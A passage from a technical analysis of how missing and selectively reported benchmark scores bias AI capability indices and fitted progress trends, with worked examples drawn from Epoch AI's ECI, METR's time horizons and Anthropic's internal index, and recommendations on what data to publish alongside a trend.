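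The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the version with one capability, and the two assumptions improved its predictions further. This is good evidence that one number doesn't fully describe capability. But four of the ten runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six, mainly on the agentic axis, while fitting the scores equally well. Choosing one solution over the other shifts the projected dates at which AI overtakes some human groups by months or years.

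In a study of trends, part of the estimated progress can come from the assumption that releases within a model family improve. A new release can still be rated below its predecessor if the scores clearly show that it is worse, but one with few scores will tend to be rated higher because of the assumption.

Legacy QA is the axis most affected by missing tests. It consists mainly of older question-answering benchmarks such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ, and the human groups rank above the best AI models on it. However, the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores for any model released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested on them scored around 90%. Newer models' positions on this axis come from the assumptions rather than their own results, so the researchers left it out of their forecasts. They suggest running the old benchmarks on current frontier models to see whether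 people are still ahead.

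## How gaps change a fitted trend line

A trend line turns errors in the models' estimated capabilities into an error in the pace of progress. Let *t* be a model's release date and *e* the number of points by which the fit overrates it. The errors change the slope of a least-squares line by

sum of (*t* − average *t*) × *e*, divided by the sum of (*t* − average *t*)².

If the fit overrates every model by the same amount, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. Errors unrelated to release date mostly cancel out, but errors that grow or shrink with release date change the slope. Missing scores can easily cause such errors, because release dates largely determine which models took which tests.

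### Errors in the links between benchmarks

Suppose the models from the first half of a period mostly took old benchmarks and those from the second half mostly took new ones. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of the new benchmarks by 5 points, it overrates every model in the second half by 5 points. For models spread evenly over *T* years, an error of *d* points that starts at the midpoint changes the slope by 1.5 × *d* / *T*. Over four years, a 5-point error adds

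1.5 × 5 / 4 = 1.9 points a year.

In the invented table, capability rises by 10 points a year. Overrating R and S by 5 points raises that to 12.

The effect on the slope also depends on where the weak link falls. If the error starts after a fraction *f* of the period, the factor of 1.5 becomes 6 × *f* × (1 − *f*). A 5-point error that affects only the last tenth of a four-year period adds just 0.7 points a year to the overall slope, although it can badly distort an estimate of the latest pace.

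Adding more models does not reduce the error from a link they share. With 40 models over four years and independent errors of about 5 points each, the slope has a standard error of about 0.7 points a year, and quadrupling the number of models would halve it. A shared 5-point error would still shift the slope by 1.9 points a year, and the usual standard error does not include that shift.

A linking error can make the trend too steep or too flat, but too steep is more likely, because new benchmarks tend to look harder than they are.

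Ho and colleagues checked how much their trend depends on the choice of benchmarks by refitting it 100 times, each time with some benchmarks dropped at random. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as their main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. The top of that range is about one and a half times the bottom, which is a large enough difference to matter. The range probably also understates the risk of relying on a few benchmarks to connect two periods, because random removal seldom takes out most of them.

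### More chances to set a record

Some models reach the recorded frontier partly by luck. If five equally good models have normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their true level. With 20 such models, it is 1.87 standard deviations above.

Suppose leading models' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and evaluators test five of these models in the first year of a series and 20 in the last. The recorded frontier then rises by about 2 points even if the models don't improve. Over four years, that adds roughly half a point a year to the trend.

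The same thing can happen within a single model's row. When a model has results for several settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest score, and the ECI does much the same. The expected top score among six equally good settings is about 0.7 standard deviations higher than among two, so if newer models come with more settings, luck raises their scores more. The effect is usually smaller than this because one model's settings share many of their errors. Part of the gain is real, since a model often does better when it reasons for longer.

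Missing scores make each model's estimate noisier, which increases the boost from luck. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors doubles the average boost. A series whose newest models have the fewest scores can therefore bend upward at the end.

### Estimates pulled toward the middle

Many fitting methods deliberately pull uncertain estimates toward a typical value, either with a regularization penalty or with a prior, an assumption about likely values made before seeing the data. In a simple version,

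estimate = middle + (evidence − middle) × *n* / (*n* + *k*),

where *n* is the number of scores a model has and *k* is the strength of the pull, measured in scores.

In the invented table, P and S have two scores each, while Q and R have three. Their true capabilities are 100, 110, 120 and 130, so the middle is 115. With *k* = 0.5, the estimates for P and S keep 80% of their distance from the middle and move to 103 and 127. Those for Q and R keep 86% and move to 110.7 and 119.3. The trend drops from 10 points a year to about 8.

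When the newest models have few scores, the pull lowers their estimates and can hide a recent speed-up. When the oldest models have few scores, it raises their estimates, which flattens the early part of the line and can make steady progress look as if it accelerated later.

Epoch AI's Bayesian fit avoids most of this problem for capabilities, but it still pulls the slopes of thinly tested benchmarks toward typical values. If that reduces a slope from 0.21 to 0.15, a score of 72% puts a model 6.3 points above the benchmark's difficulty instead of 4.5. This exaggerates differences between models on unusually steep benchmarks and shrinks them on unusually shallow ones.

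### A changing mix of skills

A trend can also bend because evaluators start testing different things. Suppose models improve by a steady 8 points a year at answering questions and a steady 14 points a year at operating a computer, and evaluators mostly test question answering until 2024 and computer use after that.

If few models took both the older tests and the new computer-use tests, there is little data on how the two are related, and the fit gives the new tests a typical slope. The estimated pace then rises from 8 to 14 points a year, so progress appears to speed up by 75%. If many models took both, the data show that computer-use scores rise quickly with capability as measured on the older tests. The fit then gives the computer-use tests a steeper slope, so each percentage point on them adds less to estimated capability, and the estimated pace stays near 8 points a year.

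Both results differ from the 11 points a year that the trend would show if the data had an equal mix of the two skills every year. An analyst needs question-answering scores for the new models and computer-use scores for the old ones to calculate that figure. Those are the scores most likely to be missing, as with the Legacy QA tests in the four-ability rebuild of the ECI.

### The unfinished latest months

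The newest models are the least tested, and an index that requires a minimum number of scores leaves some of them out at first. If the frontier is rising by 14 points a year but each record-breaking model takes three months to get enough scores, a chart of the record will be flat for the last three months and end 3.5 points too low. Comparing that endpoint with the true record a year earlier gives a pace of 10.5 points a year.

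A straight line fitted to frontier models at their release dates is less affected, because removing the last few points from a steady trend doesn't change the line's expected slope. But if progress sped up in the months those points cover, the line won't show it.

If a new model is added early, its estimated position may be too high, because the first scores to appear are often the ones its developer chose to publish. Later independent results can lower it. The end of a trend line can therefore move up or down as missing scores are added, even if no new model comes out.

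### The long trend and the short one

Ho and colleagues fitted their main trend to data from 2023 onward because they had only a few models from earlier years. When they added the earlier data, about 100 scores, the estimated pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year (95% interval 0.37 to 0.46). Their forecast for three years ahead fell from about 4.5 units to 3.8, a difference of more than a year's progress at either pace.

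A real change of pace could explain most of this. When the researchers fitted a line with one bend to the data from 2023 onward, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. The bend is in April 2024 according to their text, but in March according to the chart caption.

If frontier models are evenly spaced and the pace changes once, a single straight line through them has a slope of

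early pace + (late pace − early pace) × (3*m*² − 2*m*³),

where *m* is the share of the period after the change. From January 2023 to October 2025, *m* is 0.55, and the formula gives 0.55 units a year. Starting in January 2019 reduces *m* to 0.23 and the slope to 0.40, close to the 0.42 that the researchers found. The early scores are therefore about what one would expect if the slower pace of 2023 had also applied in the previous four years.

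Thin data could produce the same result, but only with a large error. If the true pace had been 0.55 units a year since 2019, a single line would have a slope of 0.42 only if the fit overrated the models from before 2023 by about 0.6 units on average, again assuming even spacing. That is as large as the gap Ho and colleagues estimate between GPT-3 and GPT-4. An error of that size is possible for a few models with four or five scores each, many of them on nearly saturated tests, but it is less likely than a real difference in pace.

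The comparison between GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows how fragile the early part of the trend line is. With the early data included, Ho and colleagues put the three models at 1.01, 1.62 and 2.61, so the second jump was more than one and a half times as large as the first. They note that many people were less impressed by the second jump, and suggest that the notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made it feel smaller, or that the early estimates are unreliable.

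The choice of date for GPT-3 makes this comparison even less certain. Its score belongs to text-davinci-001, a later version trained to follow instructions, which OpenAI made a default in January 2022. Progress up to GPT-4 averaged 0.22 units a year if the score is dated to GPT-3's original release in 2020, or about 0.54 if it is dated to January 2022. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, progress averaged 0.41 units a year, so the pace almost doubled using the 2020 date but fell using the 2022 date.

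The confidence intervals don't show which series gives the better slope. The interval for the long series is narrower than the one for the short series (0.45 to 0.67), although the added scores are the least reliable in the table. More years make a slope easier to estimate if the points scatter independently around a straight line. But the interval doesn't account for a shared error in the old benchmarks' estimated difficulty, or for a true trend that isn't straight.

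The later models are better tested and give better evidence of a real change. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from before September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year. Adding the pre-2023 data made the forecast worse. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was one. Ho and colleagues admit that they deliberately chose a cutoff that would make the forecast look bad, just as reasoning models were arriving.

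### Testing for a speed-up

A two-piece line will almost always bend somewhere, so the researchers used simulated data to find out how often their method gives a false alarm. In one example, 600 models come out evenly between 2020 and 2030, and the difficulty of 30 benchmarks rises steadily. At some point the models begin to improve faster, while benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the same rate. Each model takes a random 25% of the benchmarks, and the simulation keeps only scores between 5% and 95%.

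The method then estimates capabilities from these scores, picks out the frontier models and fits a two-piece line, with the bend at the date that gives the best fit. It reports an acceleration if the later slope divided by the earlier slope exceeds a set threshold.

With moderate noise, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. They detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

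When the simulated pace never changed, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. Ho and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations but needs other evidence to confirm them.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the test never misses a real doubling. With a false alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that probability to only 40%. The probability would be 64% at the lowest false alarm rate and 32% at the highest. Repeating the test after every major release also creates more chances of a false alarm than running it once.

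The simulation's gaps partly resemble those in a real score table. Removing scores below 5% and above 95% takes out the weakest models' results on the hardest tests and the strongest models' results on the easiest ones. But the other gaps are random, so models from different years still share many benchmarks. In real tables they share fewer, because evaluators often stop running a benchmark while it can still distinguish between models.

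The simulation leaves out several other mechanisms too. Its models have only one capability, so a change in the mix of tested skills can't bend the line. New models get as many tests as old ones, and no developer hides a bad score. The simulation also assumes that benchmark builders don't respond when progress speeds up, although in practice they build harder tests. Adding these features could raise or lower the false alarm rate, so 38% is best read as the rate under fairly favorable conditions.

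In the real data, the pace rose by a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. This is weak evidence against a doubling, because random error would put the estimate below 2 about half the time even if the pace had exactly doubled. Adding the pre-2023 data lowers the ratio to about 1.7 and moves the bend to mid-2024. METR's time horizons showed a similar change in 2024, when their doubling time fell from seven months to four, a factor of 1.75. Because METR used different tasks and a different method, its result is more useful as confirmation than another fit to the same table would be.

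The ECI has since shown a similar pattern. Converted to the ECI scale, the slopes before and after the bend are about 8 and 17 points a year, and Epoch AI's later figure for the frontier is 14. That is 2.3 times its figure of 6 for models without reasoning, but this ratio compares kinds of model rather than periods and probably overstates the speed-up. Developers moved much of their effort to reasoning models, which may have slowed progress in the others. Progress probably accelerated substantially in 2024, but the data don't determine by how much or exactly when.

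### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) applied the same kind of test to a single company's models. It used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), whose values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because it has too few links to the public data. For example, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives that model an ECI of 156, but its value on Anthropic's chart looks closer to 153. Mixing the two scales could create an apparent jump of about 3 points.

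Anthropic wanted to know whether its progress had accelerated, because if AI doubled the pace, that would cross a risk threshold in its safety policy. It fitted a two-piece line to only the models that had advanced its own frontier, using the highest-scoring setting for each. It tried placing the bend at each of the three previous frontier models, and the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one.

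*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on the card, gives slopes for two of these fits. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year when the bend is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 when it is at Claude Opus 4.6. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* give a ratio of about 2 for the third position, at Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of this range could come from a single jump. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line through the company's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. That line rises by 13.6 points a year. Fitting the extra 5.8 points into the 61 days after Opus 4.6 adds 35 points a year to the slope, while spreading them over the 190 days after Sonnet 4.5 adds only 11.

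| Position of the bend | Days before Mythos Preview | Ratio implied by a 5.8-point jump | Ratio on Anthropic's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 1.8 | about 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 2.2 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 3.6 | 4.28 |

The implied ratios are rough because they are calculated as if the earlier models lay exactly on the line. But they show that a ratio can be high just because the analyst put the bend close to the jump. A two-piece line also can't represent a jump followed by a return to the old pace. With no frontier model after Mythos Preview, a one-time jump and a lasting acceleration would have looked the same.

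The fit with the bend at Opus 4.6 is also very sensitive to errors in Mythos Preview's score. Overrating the model by 2 points would add 12 points a year to the slope, nearly as much as the slope before the bend. The choice of date matters even more, because Anthropic started using an early version internally on 24 February, 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6. Plotting the same score at that date would raise the implied ratio from 3.6 to about 11.

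Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it. Anthropic calculated the score's error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars show how much the score depends on which existing benchmarks are included, but not how it would change with harder ones, because every random selection from a mostly easy set is also mostly easy.

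The card reports that removing groups of benchmarks and models confirmed the slope ratio's "relative stability", which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the size of the bend varies significantly with changes to the data and method. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It used the benchmarks it normally tracks and acknowledged that this is itself a form of selection.

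The slope doesn't show what caused the jump. Anthropic attributed it to advances by human researchers, based on interviews with the people involved, but withheld the details from the public. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. If so, comparing it with the smaller Opus models can't separate the effect of model size from a change in the pace of progress.

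Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line. This favored a one-time jump over a general acceleration, but only weakly, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and came too soon afterward to benefit much from it.

Claude Mythos 5 provided a better test in June. If progress had continued at 67.4 points a year, a model released two months after Mythos Preview would have gained about 11 points. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reported a gain of 2.4 points over the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview, which is close to the old pace. Opus 4.8 was on the old trend line. Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upward once and then continued at about the same slope.

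| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Distance from estimate to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (best version, June refit) | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | 3.9 |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 4.1 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 7.0 |

In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old trend line. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and didn't interpret it as a further change of slope. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported roughly the same trend it had seen since Mythos Preview.

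The index's point estimates barely changed between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which could mean that progress slowed but is also compatible with steady progress that the available benchmarks were too easy to measure. Anthropic refits the index for each card, and the number of benchmarks behind the estimates fell from 67 for Mythos 5 to 40 for Opus 5, then rose to 46 for Mythos 5.1. The upper limits have also moved further from the estimates, while the lower limits for the last three models have stayed about 4 points below them. This is expected when tests are too easy for the models, because the scores then rule out low capabilities much better than high ones.

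## Checking and publishing a trend built on incomplete data

An analyst can test a fitted trend by changing the table or the method, refitting, and seeing how far the slope moves. Five such checks need no new test results. They can expose weak links and benchmarks with too much influence, but a bias that affects the whole table needs a different kind of analysis.

### Five ways to refit the trend

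A check of the trend can start with the fullest part of the table, where models took nearly the same tests and their estimates depend little on links between benchmarks. If the slope there differs a lot from the slope for the whole table, the links may be the cause. In the data of Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI ran only five benchmarks itself: FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. These five are well suited to this check because many of the same models took most of them under consistent settings. But they cover only mathematics, science and coding, so their slope could also differ because those subjects improved at a different pace.

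Some tables have no block of mostly filled cells large enough to be useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filtered the BenchPress table, and the fullest version they report, with 41 models and 69 benchmarks, is still more than half empty.

Dropping benchmarks at random shows whether a few of them control the result. In the 100 refits by Ho and colleagues, 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. The width of this range depends on how many benchmarks each refit leaves out, which their paper doesn't state. If benchmarks contribute about equally and independently, leaving out a fraction *f* of them gives a spread of about

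√(*f* / (1 − *f*)) × the standard error due to the choice of benchmarks.

Leaving out half of the data gives the full standard error, but leaving out a fifth gives only half of it. The error bars on Anthropic's internal index come from random 80% subsets, so they would have to be about twice as wide to show the full standard error.

The range also does not account for the choice of period. The slope for the longer period, which starts before 2023, is 0.42, just below the range.

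A third check changes the minimum number of tests per model, to see whether thinly tested models affect the trend. Ho and colleagues found that a lower minimum lets in more outliers. Outliers distort a frontier trend more than an average, because a model that the fit rates too high counts as a record, and later models that really set records are then left out of the trend. The analyst should therefore compare the lists of record-setting models as well as the slopes. Raising the minimum can also leave no models in the early years, so it helps to report how many remain in each year. Changing the minimum in either direction will not reveal an error in models with plenty of scores.

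Changing the anchor shows whether the scale depends on one odd benchmark, though it can't correct a wrong score. When Ho and colleagues replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks, the estimates tended to change very little. In principle a new anchor only shifts and stretches the scale, but their regularization penalty depends on the parameters' numerical values, so the anchor can also affect the fit. Because stretching multiplies every slope by the same factor, the analyst should compare ratios, such as the later pace divided by the earlier one, rather than points per year.

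The fifth check hides scores by date. The analyst picks a cutoff date, removes every score published after it, re-estimates the capabilities and the trend, and extends the trend line to models released later. This recreates what a forecaster had to work with at the cutoff, when the newest models had few scores and hardly any model did well on the newest benchmarks. Hiding scores at random doesn't recreate this, because it leaves later results in the table.

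In a forward test, the score's publication date matters, not the model's release date, because half of a 2024 model's scores may have been published in 2025. In their forward test on 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model released later but do not mention removing scores published later for earlier models, so their table may have included scores that a forecaster at the time would not have had.

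The test should also predict as far ahead as the intended forecast. Zeng and Papailiopoulos split their 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted scores for the newest third, giving the predictor three known scores per model. It did significantly better when trained on the middle third than on the oldest, so a test of predictions one month ahead is poor evidence about a forecast two years ahead.

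A forward test can fail because the pace of progress changed, even if the table is accurate. It can also pass when the trend is wrong, if the old and new scores share the same bias.

### Errors that random dropping leaves in place

For any subset of benchmarks, the result is roughly

estimated slope = true slope + shared error + average of the benchmarks' own errors.

Random dropping changes only the last term. If developers' publishing habits add 2 points a year to the trend on every benchmark, all 100 refits will be about 2 points a year too high. The refits may still agree closely, which would make a wrong answer look precise.

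An analyst who suspects a particular source of error, such as developer-reported scores, should remove all the data from that source and recalculate the trend. METR did this when it recalculated its time horizons without the public tasks. This check requires enough scores that are free of the suspected error, so it can't help with results that nobody published.

### Assuming that the unseen scores are lower

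For data missing not at random, statisticians work out how low the missing values would have to be to change the conclusion. They fill each gap with its predicted value minus a fixed amount, refit the model, and repeat with a larger amount step by step. They call this method delta adjustment and the amount at which the conclusion changes the tipping point.

Suppose an analyst puts frontier capability at 100 in 2022, 120 in 2024 and 152 in 2026. The pace has risen from 10 to 16 points a year, and the analyst has decided that a rise of less than 4 points a year could be noise. The 2022 and 2024 models each have scores on all ten benchmarks of suitable difficulty. The 2026 model's developer published scores on only four of ten, and the fit uses those four to predict a score of 50% on each of the other six. Every benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and equal weight.

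If the unseen scores are really 40%, their logit is −0.41, and each of the six benchmarks implies a capability 4.1 points lower. The model's estimate falls by 0.6 × 4.1 = 2.4 points to 149.6, and the later pace falls to 14.8.

| Unseen scores | Points below prediction | 2026 capability | Pace, 2024 to 2026 | Rise in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 152.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| 45% | 5 | 150.8 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
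| 40% | 10 | 149.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| 34% | 16 | 148.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 12% | 38 | 140.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

The claim of an acceleration fails when the unseen scores are about 16 points below prediction. Removing the speed-up altogether takes 38 points.

Whether a 16-point gap is plausible depends on how much scores scatter. If a developer publishes every result that beats expectation and withholds the rest, the published scores average 0.8 standard deviations above expectation and the hidden ones 0.8 below, so the hidden scores are 1.6 standard deviations lower than the published ones predict. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the gap is 8 points, half the tipping point. If it is 10 points, about the typical held-out error in Ho and colleagues' fit, the gap is 16 points, just enough to overturn the claim. The analyst would then need evidence that the developer left out most of the six scores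 for other reasons, or would have to get some of those tests run.

The shift matters in this example because only the newest model is missing scores. If all three models were missing six of their ten scores, the shift would lower all three by about the same amount, and the paces would stay at 10 and 16.

In a real table, the shift should be made in logits, so that no score falls below zero, and applied only to missing scores that a developer could have withheld. Upward shifts are worth trying too, because developers also leave out tests on which their models would score near the maximum.

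Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set records on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 14.2 points a year. If the ECI estimates for the seven models after GPT-5 are all too high by the same amount, each point of error adds 0.84 points a year to that slope.

The gap of 0.12 units that Ho and colleagues found between reported and unreported benchmarks equals about 3 ECI points. Even if the whole gap applied to those seven models and to none before them, the slope would still be 11.7. Lowering it to 6, Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning, would take an error of nearly 10 points. The seven models' 90% intervals extend at most 3.2 points below their estimates. Selective reporting could therefore explain some of the pace, but is unlikely to explain the whole difference between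 models with and without reasoning.

### METR's test of its modeling choices

METR's March 2026 note, published after it corrected a mistake, is a good example of reporting how much results depend on the method. Until 3 March, METR's fit included a regularization penalty that made every model's success curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Earlier models' 80% horizons, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, changed more than their 50% horizons.

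The steepness of the curve, β, matters because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to show where a strong model starts to fail. In METR's formula,

50% horizon = 80% horizon × 4^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which implies a β of about 0.6. With the same 80% horizon and a β of 0.7, its 50% horizon would be 8.4 hours.

Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. To show this, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The improved record lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper.

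METR then tried 11 alternatives to its standard curve:

| Change | Versions tried |
|---|---|
| One steepness shared by all models | Logistic curve |
| Room for failures on easy tasks | Logistic curve with a maximum success rate of 99.5%; the same, with repeated attempts at a task tending to succeed or fail together |
| A different curve | Cauchy; Weibull |
| Fitting by squared error | Logistic; Cauchy |
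| No fixed formula | Local linear fit; monotone spline; isotonic fit; rolling average |

For recent models, other reasonable modeling choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also hid each family of similar tasks in turn and predicted the hidden results. The curve with one shared steepness predicted them best, and it gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours.

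The human completion times also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

METR estimated the effect using SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. With this correction, the standard curve gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than without it. Three of the other curves gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, much closer agreement than before. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged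 and sometimes more than doubled it.

A large change in the newest horizon can have a small effect on a long trend. Cutting that horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at METR's doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. If the correction grew steadily from zero to 20% over two years, the doubling time would lengthen only from 89 to 93 days. The SIMEX correction would lengthen it to 97 days. Estimates of the pace over the last few months would change much more.

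METR says that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates inside its confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions, and it considers task selection the larger uncertainty. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because the intervals come from resampling tasks and attempts, which leaves out errors from the choice of curve, and because most of the alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons.

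### What to publish with a trend

Other people can repeat these checks only if the published data show whether each score was measured by an independent evaluator, reported by the developer, or estimated. Readers can then refit the trend without the developers' figures or without the estimates.

These marks have to be in the downloadable file as well as on the website. Otherwise estimates can end up in somebody else's trend, as happened with Artificial Analysis's estimates. Epoch AI's separate database of AI models has a good format, with a confidence field that describes estimated values in terms of 90% confidence intervals.

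The release should also show which cells are empty, because the fill rate alone does not. Ho and colleagues included a more useful chart, a grid in date order showing how many models have scores on both benchmarks in each pair. Readers can use it to find periods that only one or two benchmarks connect.

Each snapshot needs a date, and old snapshots should stay available. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as a combination of 41 benchmarks, but the index has since grown to 59. GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 in one Epoch AI table and 141.1 in another. The gap equals about two months of frontier progress and may come from new data, a new method or the treatment of reasoning settings. Someone who compared two models using a value from each table could mistake this gap for a difference between the models.

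The uncertainty interval for the trend's slope should include the uncertainty about missing scores. Intervals for individual models don't show which errors the models share, so they are not enough. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI normally draws 4,000 plausible sets of capabilities from its Bayesian fit. An analyst could pick out the frontier models in each set, fit a line to them, and report the range of the slopes. With imputed scores, the completed tables from multiple imputation serve the same purpose.

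### What three projects publish

Epoch AI, BenchPress and Every Eval Ever each do part of this well.

| | Epoch AI's index | BenchPress | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of scores | The 2025 paper separates benchmarks that Epoch AI ran from outside ones | A web address for every score | A field for whether the developer, an independent party or the record's contributor ran the test |
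| Conflicting scores | Keeps the best across settings | Uses one, by a fixed order of sources | Keeps all of them |
| Missing scores | Leaves them out of the fit | Predicts them, with a 90% interval for each | Leaves them missing |
| Empty cells | Grid of shared models in the 2025 paper | Chart of every filled and empty cell | No single filtered table; users build their own |
| Changes over time | Values can shift with each refit | Fixed May 2026 snapshot for the paper, with later updates | Accepted records stay unchanged; corrections and retractions are explicit |

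Epoch AI describes uncertainty most fully, and it publishes its code and the assumptions behind its fit. But its paper labels whole benchmarks rather than individual scores, and the benchmarks it takes from outside can mix developers' scores with independent ones. BenchPress makes it easiest to trace a score to its source, though not always to whoever ran the test.

Every Eval Ever has the most suitable format for recording who ran a test. It also keeps both conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, so an analyst can see the disagreement instead of relying on someone else's choice of score. However, users have to remove duplicates themselves and could count one run twice.

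Many of its fields are also blank. Averaging over 31 source formats, Batzner and colleagues found that 96% of records link to the benchmark's source, but only 27% name the platform that ran the model and 23% give the temperature setting. When every row is counted equally, the platform is missing or marked unknown in 98%. So an analyst often can't tell whether two scores differ because of the models or the setup.

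Saved answers can partly make up for this. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores with the official records question by question. On one reasoning test, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored zero. In the new run, Pythia gave real answers and scored low but above zero. An analyst with only the official average would have treated that zero as a measure of the model's ability.
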